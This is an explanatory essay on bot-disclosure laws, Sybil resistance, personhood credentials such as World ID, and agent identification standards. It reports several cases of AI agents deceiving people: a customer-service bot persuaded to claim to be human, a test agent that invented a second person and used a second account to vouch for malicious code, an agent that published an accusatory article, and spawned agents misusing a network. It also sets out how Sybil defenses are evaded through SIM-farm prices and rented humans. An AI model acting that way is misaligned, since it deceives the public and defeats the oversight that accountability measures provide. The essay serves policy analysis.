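People who intend harm have no reason to label their bots. The committee accepts this, but argues that disclosure by law-abiding operators would teach the public how common bots are and make people more careful. Labels could also make people less careful. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without a warning. Likewise, if honest bots carry labels, people may assume that an unlabelled account is human.

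A better reply is that many harmful agents have careless operators. The resident with the muddled digest would probably leave the provider's default settings alone, so a disclosure built into the agent would stay. This is a good reason to put the duty on providers, as the EU does, though that approach works less well for software that anyone can edit.

Even a provider that tries to comply may fail. The committee describes a WIRED test in which a Bland AI customer service bot, told to disclose that it was AI, was easily persuaded to claim that it was human. The agent in the AI Security Institute's runaway test went further and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented a second person to vouch for it. A law that punishes only intentional deception would be hard to apply to such cases, whereas AB 410 would have made the user responsible for making sure the bot told the truth.

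These laws have very little enforcement record. California's 2019 law seems to have led to no public case in more than seven years, and no fine under Article 50(1) seems to have been announced in its first four months. Authorities have used older laws against bots. In January 2019, New York's attorney general used the state's ordinary laws against deception to reach a settlement with Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and likes from automated accounts. Devumi was a business with customers and a bank account, and a newspaper investigation had already exposed it.

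### What disclosure changes

Experiments show that an AI label can strongly affect how people treat a bot. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers weren't told it was a bot, but purchases fell by about 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. Customers who were told were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable, although it was equally capable. The effect was smaller among people with experience of AI, so it may have shrunk since 2019 as chatbots have become common.

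Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar drawback to disclosure in a repeated game where each player can gain by cheating a partner, but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than humans at persuading people to cooperate when people thought the bots were human, but lost that advantage when people knew they were bots.

Labels seem to weaken written arguments much less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

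The last result is the most relevant to an agent that publishes accusations, though it concerns arguments about policy rather than claims about a named person. It suggests that a label on Harbour Watch's post might do little to protect the electrician's reputation. The reaction to MJ Rathbun's article also suggests this, because about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, which was openly an AI.

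## Sybil resistance, or limiting how many accounts one actor can hold

Suppose 20 accounts reply to Harbour Watch's accusation, saying that the electrician took their deposits too. The accusation now looks much more convincing, but one operator may be running all 21 accounts. A bot-disclosure law would at best label each one. Sybil resistance limits how many accounts the operator can have, or makes each extra account harder or more expensive to get.

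### Why one actor can pose as many

John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why it is hard to limit how many accounts one actor holds. He considered computers that know one another only through messages, so each must work out whether two names, which he called identities, belong to different parties. A computer can ask a trusted authority, test the other parties itself, or rely on names it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proved that the last two methods fail under realistic conditions if there is no trusted authority.

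Two strangers can prove that they are different only by doing something together that one of them could not do alone. For example, a forum could send each applicant a random number y and ask for numbers x and z such that

hash(x, y, z) ends in n zeros

A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, so applicants can only guess. Each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of succeeding. If n is 20, an applicant needs about a million guesses on average, while the forum can check the answer with one calculation.

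The forum has to make the puzzle easy enough for the member with the least computing power. An attacker with ρ times that power can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and pass as ρ people. A forum that admits someone with an old phone will therefore admit 500 accounts from a rented server that is 500 times as fast. The forum also has to test everybody at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can open an unlimited number of accounts with one machine by solving the puzzles one after another.

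Vouching doesn't prevent one actor from holding many accounts. If the forum accepts anyone whom q members vouch for, an attacker with q accounts can vouch for as many more as they like. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain extra accounts if members test newcomers at different times. With 600 honest members and a requirement of 20 vouchers, the attacker can present a different name to each group of 20 and get 600 / 20 = 30 accounts.

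A system without an authority can resist Sybil attacks only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone is tested at the same time, and more existing participants vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur thought no large system could meet these conditions. His result depends mostly on this practical judgement, which is hard to dispute for a website that serves both phones and data centres, because their resources are so unequal.

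Douceur also pointed out that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A scheme that allows one account per IP address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, as Nymble did when it blocked vandals who used Tor. A forum that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* also says that only a trusted authority could eliminate the attack completely, but that somebody must check in person or by hand that each applicant is new, and must find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Most websites just make extra accounts harder to get.

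### When extra accounts are worth buying

An attack with k accounts pays as long as

G(k) > k × c

where G(k) is what the operator gains from k accounts and c is the price of one.

For accounts that need a phone number, there are good figures for c. Platforms commonly text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of a number for long enough to receive that code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

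| Country of the phone number | One verification | 100 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |

If a spammer's accounts each earn 50 cents before the platform bans them, 1,000 accounts bring in $500. With American phone numbers those accounts cost $260, so the attack is profitable. With Australian numbers they cost $3,240, so the attack loses money and the spammer gives up.

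By contrast, if 20 fake neighbours win the rival electrician a job with a $400 profit, he loses money only if each account costs more than $20. The 20 accounts would cost him $2 at the British price and $98.60 at the Japanese one, so no price in the table would stop him. The Zurich researchers' 34 Reddit accounts would have cost less than $9 at the American average. Higher prices mainly deter people who need many accounts and earn little from each.

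An account costs somewhat more than these figures, because the operator also needs an email address and an internet connection that the platform hasn't blocked. Failed verifications can raise the cost further. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a vendor charges 26 cents even for failures, a working account costs about $1.24 at the first success rate and at most 29 cents at the second. The success rates differed largely because of the type of SIM. Platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, but a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

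The team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules, and suggests that regulating SIM cards elsewhere would discourage manipulation. This is plausible for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, which suggests that buyers wanted local numbers. The team found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing. On platforms like these, c is the price in the cheapest country the platform accepts, so one country's rules do little to protect its own residents.

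Requiring photo identification for SIM cards also has a drawback that the index doesn't measure. The phone company gets a verified name for every number, so the former apprentice could no longer buy an untraceable phone to join the forum. The requirement is a little like South Korea's real-name rule, except that the phone company holds the records instead of the website.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* describes an ideal in which a person's first account is free and every further one is impossibly expensive. Phone numbers are far from this ideal because an operator's hundredth number costs about the same as the first.

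### Puzzles, deposits and friends

Websites once had a way around Douceur's problem of unequal machines: CAPTCHAs, puzzles that only people could solve, such as reading distorted letters. These use up human attention, which is more evenly distributed than computing power. But even before models could read the letters, a bot could send the puzzle to a paid human for a fraction of a cent, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). That is less than the cheapest phone verification.

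A deposit, or stake, costs honest people less than attackers. If the town forum held $50 for each account and returned it after a year of good behaviour, an honest member would lose only the use of the money. An operator with 21 accounts would have to deposit $1,050 and would lose all of it if the forum discovered the accounts. But some honest members don't have a spare $50. The apprentice could also lose the deposit if the forum believed the electrician, and paying it might reveal the apprentice's name.

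Deposits also don't limit how many accounts a rich actor can hold. The Ethereum blockchain requires 32 ether for each validator, an account that helps to confirm transactions, so someone with 320 ether can run ten. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues worry in *Proof-of-Personhood* that large holders could gain a monopoly this way. They also argue that systems that ration influence by computing puzzles waste electricity and still concentrate power.

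Another approach uses friendships. An operator can freely create a million fake accounts and connect them to one another, but needs real people's cooperation to connect them to anyone else. SybilLimit, a design that Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2008, relies on this constraint. They called a link between a real member and a fake account an attack edge.

To decide whether to accept a newcomer, a member's software takes many short random walks through the network, from friend to friend, and records the last link in each. The newcomer's software does the same. If both are honest, their walks probably share at least one last link, much as two people in a modest crowd probably share a birthday. Walks that start among the fake accounts mostly stay there, because few links lead out. The member accepts a newcomer whose walks share a last link with their own, but limits how many newcomers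 can get in through any one link.

In a network of n honest accounts, SybilLimit accepts at most on the order of log n fake accounts for each attack edge:

accepted fakes per attack edge = O(log n)

The O in SybilLimit's O(log n) bound means that the true limit may be a fixed multiple of log n. An earlier design, SybilGuard, allowed on the order of √n × log n. In tests on a network of a million members, SybilLimit let in about 200 times fewer fake accounts than SybilGuard. The bound doesn't depend on how many fake accounts the operator creates. If the limit is ten per attack edge, an operator who tricks 50 members into accepting a friend request can get about 500 accounts accepted, whether the operator has created a thousand fakes or a million.

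This doesn't contradict Douceur, because SybilLimit assumes that honest people are well connected and that attackers find it hard to make friends with them. The second assumption is weaker now that an agent can hold friendly conversations with thousands of strangers at once, and the Zurich experiment showed that Reddit users would accept a language model as a person worth listening to. Each friendship an agent makes might allow it ten accounts. Someone with few connections, such as a woman who has moved to a new town to escape her partner, may be unable to get an account at all. The map of friendships could also help somebody work out who she is.

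### How a personhood credential works

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores pseudonym parties, where people gather in person at the same time and each leaves with one digital token. Because nobody can be in two places at once, one person can't collect tokens at two gatherings. The parties meet Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test together, without recording anyone's name. The paper separates identity, which distinguishes one person from another, from personhood, which entitles every real person to take part.

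A personhood credential is a form of proof of personhood. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that a website accepting it learn only that a real person is behind an account and whether that person already has an account there. The issuer and the websites must be unable to trace or connect a person's accounts, even if they pool their records. The issuer could be a government that gives a credential to everyone with a tax number, or a private company.

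The largest private scheme is World ID, from the company World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. People verify themselves by having a device called an Orb scan their irises. Worldcoin's developer documentation, written when the project still had that name, and WorldDAO's *Worldcoin protocol* describe how a scan leads to a pseudonym. In simplified form:

1. The person's phone creates a random secret number, s, and keeps it.
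2. The phone calculates a public value C = H(s), where H is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from C to s. The Orb checks that this person's irises are new to the system, and World adds C to a public list.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone calculates a code for that forum alone, N = H(s, forum). World calls this code a nullifier.
4. The phone sends N to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that N comes from a secret whose public value is somewhere on the list. The forum can't tell which entry it is.
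5. The forum checks whether it has seen N before. If not, it opens an account. If it later bans the account, it keeps N and refuses anyone who presents it again.

A person always gets the same code, N, on the same forum, so a second application fails. On another website the person gets a different code. Even if the two sites and World compared their lists, they could not find out that the codes belong to one person. Nymble's two managers, by contrast, could have traced a Tor user by combining their records.

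World has since changed the design. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that since April 2026 a World ID has belonged to an account instead of one phone, so people can recover it or replace its keys. Each verification now produces a single-use code, which makes people even harder to track. But such a code cannot by itself show that a banned person has returned, so a forum that wants to enforce bans also needs a marker that stays the same.

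The guarantee covers only the credential. Adler and colleagues note that websites can still recognise people through their browsers, and a language model could identify the apprentice from posts about a trade exam and a football team.

A ban is also much more serious when a person can't get a second account. Nymble's bans ended at midnight, but a forum that required personhood credentials could exclude someone for life without knowing who they were. If the electrician persuaded the moderators that the apprentice's warning was a lie, the apprentice could not return under another name with better evidence. Adler and colleagues recognise that bans could exclude harmless users who broke a rule by accident.

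One proposal is to have several issuers, each of which gives a person only one credential. Someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on a forum that accepts them all, and would still have one account after two bans. That weakens the limit slightly, but it means that no single issuer can shut a person out of the internet. A hostile government that controlled the only issuer could silence critics by refusing them credentials. Even a well-meaning government would leave people out at first if it relied on existing identity documents, because about 850 million people have no official identification.

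### World's reach and the regulators

Nearly 18 million people had verified themselves with an iris-scanning Orb by April 2026, less than 2% of World's goal of one billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). The company behind World was laying off staff by June. In October it opened its identity app to people in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. The company also began offering its checks to banks, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

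The eighteen million people who hold a World ID are about 0.2% of the world's population. If they were spread evenly, a town of 20,000 would have about 44 of them, so the electrician's forum could not require a World ID without losing nearly everyone. It could accept either a World ID or a phone number, but then attackers would use phone numbers.

Several authorities have also acted against the scanning. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting biometric data there for up to three months, after complaints that it had scanned minors and given people too little information. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop in May 2024, finding the face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's authority banned it from paying people for scans, saying that money could distort their consent. Kenya's High Court ordered World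 in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Governments have lifted some of the earlier restrictions, according to Adler and colleagues.

These orders mostly concern how World collected data, which leaves open whether personhood credentials could work without irises or payments. But the objection to payment also matters for Sybil resistance, because people who verify themselves for money may be willing to let someone else use the resulting credential.

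### People who rented out their credentials

Idena is a blockchain that tried to give each person one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) examined its history from launch in August 2019 until May 2022.

Idena used a timed test instead of documents or scans. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles by picking the order of pictures that told a sensible story. Because everyone took the test together, even an unusually quick person could maintain only two or three accounts. The study found no bots that had created accounts by solving the puzzles. However, the study period ended before language models became good at interpreting pictures, so this result is a poor guide to how well the puzzles would work now.

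Idena's designers also tried to stop people from selling accounts. Idena locked up 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the account's secret key and withdraw the stake immediately after the sale, so buyers had good reason not to trust sellers.

Operators found they could hire people instead of buying accounts. In December 2020, an operator in Russia admitted to finding more than 500 people willing to take the tests for local currency. An operator in Indonesia later admitted to more than 1,400 paid accounts. Some operators modified the software so that participants never saw the keys to their own accounts. One operator in Egypt shared images of children taking part, though it's unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this practice puppeteering.

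In March 2021, Idena let accounts join openly declared pools, partly to make pooling visible. Pools became cheaper to run, and the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 grew from 22% in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. By then, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and distributed about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred most of this from the blockchain's public records. Accounts in each of the 31 largest pools made transactions at the same moment or one after another and sent their earnings to the same place, which suggests that one person held all the keys. Some participants may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. The team thinks this was rare because nobody advertised such a service and almost nobody complained publicly about being cheated, as some customers surely would have. That argument is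 reasonable but indirect. One of the three researchers founded Idena and another holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure of the original design, although that failure helps justify the design that replaced it.

Renting a person costs money, so the earlier condition still applies, with the rent in place of c. The study estimates the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. If operators paid those wages for half an hour's work, each verification cost them $1.09 in Russia or $0.36 in Indonesia, within the price range of phone verifications in the Cambridge index. The participants' actual pay is unknown. An Idena account earned a median reward of $14 per round, so operators could have paid much more and still made a profit.

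Idena created this market by paying every verified account. A forum that paid nothing would attract fewer puppeteers, but anyone who wanted to manipulate it could still offer people money. Renting people is also harder to expand than buying phone numbers. The rival electrician can now get 20 phone codes from a website in a few minutes. If each fake neighbour required a different person, he would have to persuade 20 people to help him, any of whom might tell someone, and he could not use anyone who was banned on that forum again.

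Adler and colleagues expected "authentication farms" of this kind and proposed making credentials expire or regularly checking that the original holder still has them. Idena required such a check every one to three weeks, and the operators paid people to come back for it. Regular checks protect much better against theft than against a holder who agrees to let someone else use the credential.

### Lending a credential to an agent

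A person can use a personhood credential to open an account and then let an agent run it. The site's check was accurate when the account opened, but the credential doesn't reveal the handover. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who has an agent deceive people through a verified dating profile. They argue that a deceiver does less damage with one profile than with a hundred. That is true of dating scams, but an agent needs only one account to libel someone.

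World began to support lending openly in March 2026, when it released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate a World ID to an AI agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, described this as helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". According to Browserbase, a company that rents web browsers to agents, the operator first verifies at an Orb, then registers the agent's digital wallet address in AgentBook, a public register on World's blockchain. A website can look up that address to check that a unique human is behind the agent, without learning who it is.

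A site can then set limits per human instead of per agent. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports a trial sale that limited each person to one item, however many agents they used. World has also opened the scheme to users of OpenClaw, the program that MJ Rathbun ran on.

A credential lent to an agent proves much less than one a person uses directly. It shows that some human allowed the agent to act, but not that the human read what the agent wrote, understood the agent's instructions or was awake at the time. MJ Rathbun's operator could have passed the check and then left the agent alone for the same 59 hours.

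Limiting each person to one account makes bans more effective. If GitHub had required a credential and allowed each person only one machine account, it could have banned MJ Rathbun and refused the operator's next agent. The AI Security Institute's agent used a second GitHub account to vouch for its malicious code, and it could not have verified that account under such a rule. Adler and colleagues expect such bans to encourage people to supervise their agents, since someone whose agent causes harm could be barred from using verified agents on that site.

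This works only if the credential belongs to the agent's operator. If the rival electrician rented a stranger's World ID for Harbour Watch, a ban would fall on the stranger, who might never hear of it, and the rival could rent another ID.

Lending may also weaken the protection against tracking. Browserbase points out that an agent can use the same wallet to prove that it has a human behind it and to pay for services. This is convenient, but if the agent shows every website the same wallet address, the sites can use it to link the agent's activity, and its payments may reveal its owner. A separate wallet for each site would better protect an operator who needs to stay unnamed, if the sites and the register allow it.

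### Sybil resistance beside bot-disclosure laws

Sybil resistance and bot-disclosure laws both address misleading accounts, but Sybil resistance concerns how many accounts one actor holds, while the laws concern whether an account is automated. The first column below covers Sybil-resistance schemes, from phone checks to personhood credentials.

| | Sybil resistance | Bot-disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
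| Claim made | The holder has no more than the allowed number of accounts | The account is automated |
| Who can check it | The website, before the account opens | Usually nobody directly; an authority can investigate afterwards |
| If the actor lies | A forged credential fails, but a bought number or a rented person passes | Nothing happens until an authority proves it and finds the operator |
| Does a victim get a defendant? | Not from a personhood credential; perhaps from phone or payment records | Usually not, because most of these laws don't require a name |
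| Cost to human anonymity | Small with an unlinkable credential, large where a phone number requires identification; people without either may be shut out | Small for most people, but someone mistaken for a bot may have to prove otherwise |

Bot-disclosure laws work best on honest or careless operators, such as the resident with the muddled digest. Disclosure would tell that resident's readers that software wrote the accusation. Sybil resistance wouldn't have given them that information or stopped one mistaken post. A disclosure requirement also costs little and needs no new infrastructure, so even a small forum could enforce one.

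Sybil resistance works better against dishonest operators than measures that rely on their word. A forum can refuse a second account without proving intent, finding the operator or waiting for a prosecutor. If the site had required credentials limited to one per person, the Zurich team would have needed 34 cooperative people to verify its 34 accounts. It could still have used one unlabeled account to post invented life stories that readers took for a person's.

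Labels and account limits each cover part of what the other misses. If the forum only required labels, readers of the electrician's thread might see 21 accounts that all admit to being bots, without being able to tell that one operator runs them. A limit alone might leave one account, which readers could take for a neighbour. Using both would leave one labelled account, and if the operator removed the label and the forum noticed, the operator would find a ban hard to evade. Lent credentials make labels more necessary, because readers could otherwise mistake proof that a human is behind an account for proof that a human is writing.

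A personhood credential would only partly rebut an accusation that the apprentice is an undisclosed bot, since someone might have lent the credential to an agent. But the forum might consider it reason enough to look at the post itself before demanding a name.

Adler and colleagues suggest that verification could stay voluntary, because trustworthy operators would choose to verify their agents and readers would become suspicious of the rest. This depends on honest people being able to get verified easily. Only about one person in 500 has a World ID, so readers can infer almost nothing from its absence. If credentials became common, readers would also become suspicious of people who had none, including those with the best reasons to avoid an iris scan or a government issuer.

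Neither method gives the electrician someone to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits over an agent's harm depend on identifying the person behind it, which a personhood credential does not do. An issuer could keep a record of which person received which pseudonym and release it under a court order. The electrician could then identify Harbour Watch's operator, unless that operator had rented the credential. But the issuer would hold a record like the one at anon.penet.fi, and the apprentice would have to trust the issuer never to reveal a name to the wrong person.

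## Agent IDs and signed web requests

A World ID that someone lends to an agent shows only that some human is behind the agent. An agent ID would give a website information about the agent itself, such as which company runs it and whom to contact if it misbehaves. Researchers and engineers have proposed several versions, which differ mostly in whether they identify the company, the particular agent or the person using it.

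### What an agent ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which roughly means one user's session with it. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

Each ID would consist of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and the attributes are any information attached to it. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a document describing the system, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. They think an ID may need to include the user's identity only when the stakes are high, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see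 that identity.

A website would normally receive the ID with the agent's request, and an auditor or regulator might get it later from the website's records. Suppose a user's agent creates a dozen other agents, hosted by several companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone service stores each agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from these IDs back to the first agent and ask the company running it who its user is. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this with IP addresses, in which case the IDs would mainly save time.

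A website must also be able to check that an ID is genuine. Ordinary web encryption prevents an attacker from altering an ID on its way to the site, and a digital signature prevents an attacker from inventing one in a reputable company's name. To prevent an attacker from copying a real ID and attaching it to a different agent, the company has to bind the ID to the particular message the agent is sending. Even a genuine ID can contain outdated information. Chan and colleagues also warn that a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user, so investigators should not rely on IDs alone.

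### A credential that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add the user's permission. They build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to a website with a Google account or allow an app to read their calendar. Under their scheme, an agent would carry three tokens, which are signed pieces of data:

- **The user's ID token** comes from an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that vouches for the user.
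- **The agent-ID token** describes the agent, much like the IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.
- **The delegation token** refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it.

The resident who wanted a weekly digest of complaints about local tradespeople could sign a delegation token that lets the agent read the forum until the end of the year but not post. If the agent then tried to publish its mistaken accusation, the forum would check the token and refuse the post. The agent would still have confused two people with the same surname, but only the resident would see the mistake.

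This works only if the forum checks such tokens and the agent can't log in with the resident's password. Someone also has to write the permissions, and South and colleagues suggest that users describe them in plain English, have a language model translate them into strict rules, and then approve the result. The model may mistranslate, and people who see too many approval screens stop reading them. Software can enforce a ban on posting but not a ban on posting falsehoods, so a token that allowed posting would not have protected the electrician.

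Delegation becomes harder to verify when agents delegate to other agents. If the resident's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the forum needs to check the whole chain. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along the chain trace the permission back to the original human.

### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a narrower proposal that lets a website check which company's agent is making a request. Engineers are developing it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose Harbour Watch runs on a commercial service at agents.example and wants to post on the forum at town.example.

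1. **The key.** The company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a standard address on its website.
2. **The text to sign.** Before the agent's request goes out, the company's software assembles a short text. In simplified form, it reads:

   site: town.example
   signer: agents.example
   created: 10:02:00
   expires: 10:03:00
   key: k7

3. **The signature.** The software uses the private key to calculate a signature for exactly this text, and attaches both to the request.
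4. **The site's check.** The forum downloads the public key from agents.example, reconstructs the text from the request it received, and tests whether the signature matches. The test fails if anyone has changed a single character. The forum also rejects the request if it arrives after 10:03.

If the check succeeds, someone with agents.example's private key signed a request to this forum at about that time. A user-agent string is much weaker evidence, because any program can put any company's name in it.

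The signature does not identify the customer. The company may use the same key for a million customers, and only its own records show which of them was using the agent at 10:02. The electrician could ask the forum to send the company a complaint with the time and the signature. The company could then warn the customer or suspend the account without revealing a name.

A basic signature also doesn't cover the content of the post. In the example, the company signed the name of the forum but none of the words about the electrician. If the company also signed a hash of the message and the forum kept a copy, the electrician would have much better evidence in court.

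An operator who runs an agent at home can buy a domain name and publish a key there. The signature on the agent's requests then shows only that the same key holder has returned, as it did for Froomkin's "Andrea". A forum could ban that key, but the operator could replace it by buying another domain.

### Limiting traffic without names

A forum mainly worried about floods of posts may not need to know which company or customer sent them. Privacy Pass, which grew out of Cloudflare's work on Tor visitors, lets a site limit traffic with anonymous tokens. The IETF published it as a standard in 2024. One version uses a blind signature, another of David Chaum's inventions, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it.

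The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Its signature on a token m is the remainder when mᵈ is divided by n, written mᵈ mod n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder mod n, which gives m if the signature is valid. The values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 are enough to show the method, though real keys are hundreds of digits long and real systems sign a hash of the token.

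1. The agent's software picks a token, m = 5, and a secret number, r = 2. It disguises the token by calculating m × rᵉ = 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. It sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that this customer has not used up the day's allowance. It signs the disguised token by calculating 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, and sends back 28.
3. The software removes the disguise by dividing by r, which gives 28 / 2 = 14.
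4. The software gives the forum the token 5 and the signature 14. The forum calculates 14³ mod 33 = 5, so the signature is genuine. It records the token as spent and accepts one post.

The issuer knows the customer but has seen only 7 and 28, while the forum has seen only 5 and 14. They cannot match these numbers even if they compare records, because for any token, some value of r would have turned it into 7.

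If the issuer gives each customer ten tokens a day, nobody can make more than ten posts a day with one customer account. Someone with 50 accounts gets 500 tokens a day, so the limit depends on the issuer's Sybil resistance. The forum also can't recognise a banned customer, as it could with Nymble, because a new token looks unrelated to the old ones.

### Standards and adoption

At the end of 2025, few agents identified themselves in a way that websites could check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. For seven, the developers had published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses, so a site could check one against the other. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.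 The index stops at 31 December 2025, so more agents may sign theirs now. It also relied on companies' documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour.

*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a more recent figure from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots. Of the agent sessions Arkose classified as legitimate in its report for the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% gave the website no verified information about the agent's identity or the party it was acting for. Arkose has an interest in showing that websites need help, and it decided which sessions counted as agents and which as legitimate. Its figure counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the index's count of products. Both sources still suggest that a site which turned away every agent without a verified ID would lose most of the agents it might want.

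Companies also have a reason to leave their agents unsigned, because a site can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that assistants fetching pages for a user "work just like a human assistant" and need not follow the rules sites publish for crawlers. A shop may also prefer human visitors for commercial reasons, since an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement.

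Some engineers want standards that would record more than a company's name. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on how to record who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. An accompanying draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes an audit trail from the user's intent to the final act. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, but the session took place at its IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco that November. It is unclear whether a working group will follow.

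In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes another discussion at IETF 127, between the groups responsible for OAuth and for the identity of software that runs across several systems. The groups had trouble with the basic question of whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Chan and colleagues had chosen the running copy two years earlier, but existing protocols don't always make the distinction.

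### "How to Count AIs"

Arbel and colleagues show why counting agents is hard with a story set in 2030. A user asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to look for nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

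Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of "thin" identity, which means tying each act to a human who can answer for it, from that of "thick" identity, which means telling the agents apart so that the law can penalize the one that acted. To explain why thick identity matters, they imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing one deters neither, and the law should treat them as a single actor.

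It is hard to know which of these cases applies to AI agents. Copies of an agent may share a goal or compete with one another. An agent's model, instructions and memory can also be replaced bit by bit until little of the original remains. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its model's internal numbers.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the counting problem with a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. The managing agent would hold the company's private key and issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect network settings, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank could check a token against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Whatever an agent did with a valid token would legally be the company's act, so the company could not blame a rogue copy.

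This would solve thin identity for registered agents, because every A-corp would have a human owner on record. The argument for thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues expect managing agents to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's money, and companies that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. That may work for an agent running a warehouse, but an agent publishing one false accusation needs hardly any money and has little to lose.

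Even a registered A-corp might not pay the electrician much. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have put into the company. If the accusation cost the electrician $30,000 in lost work and Harbour Watch's company held $500, the electrician would recover $500. A court could sometimes make the owner pay the rest, for example if the owner had given the company too little capital for the risks it took. Arbel and colleagues recommend that courts do this readily.

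### An operator who registers nothing

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but the electrician never chose to deal with Harbour Watch. They would eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to carry A-corp credentials, and require businesses to check those credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

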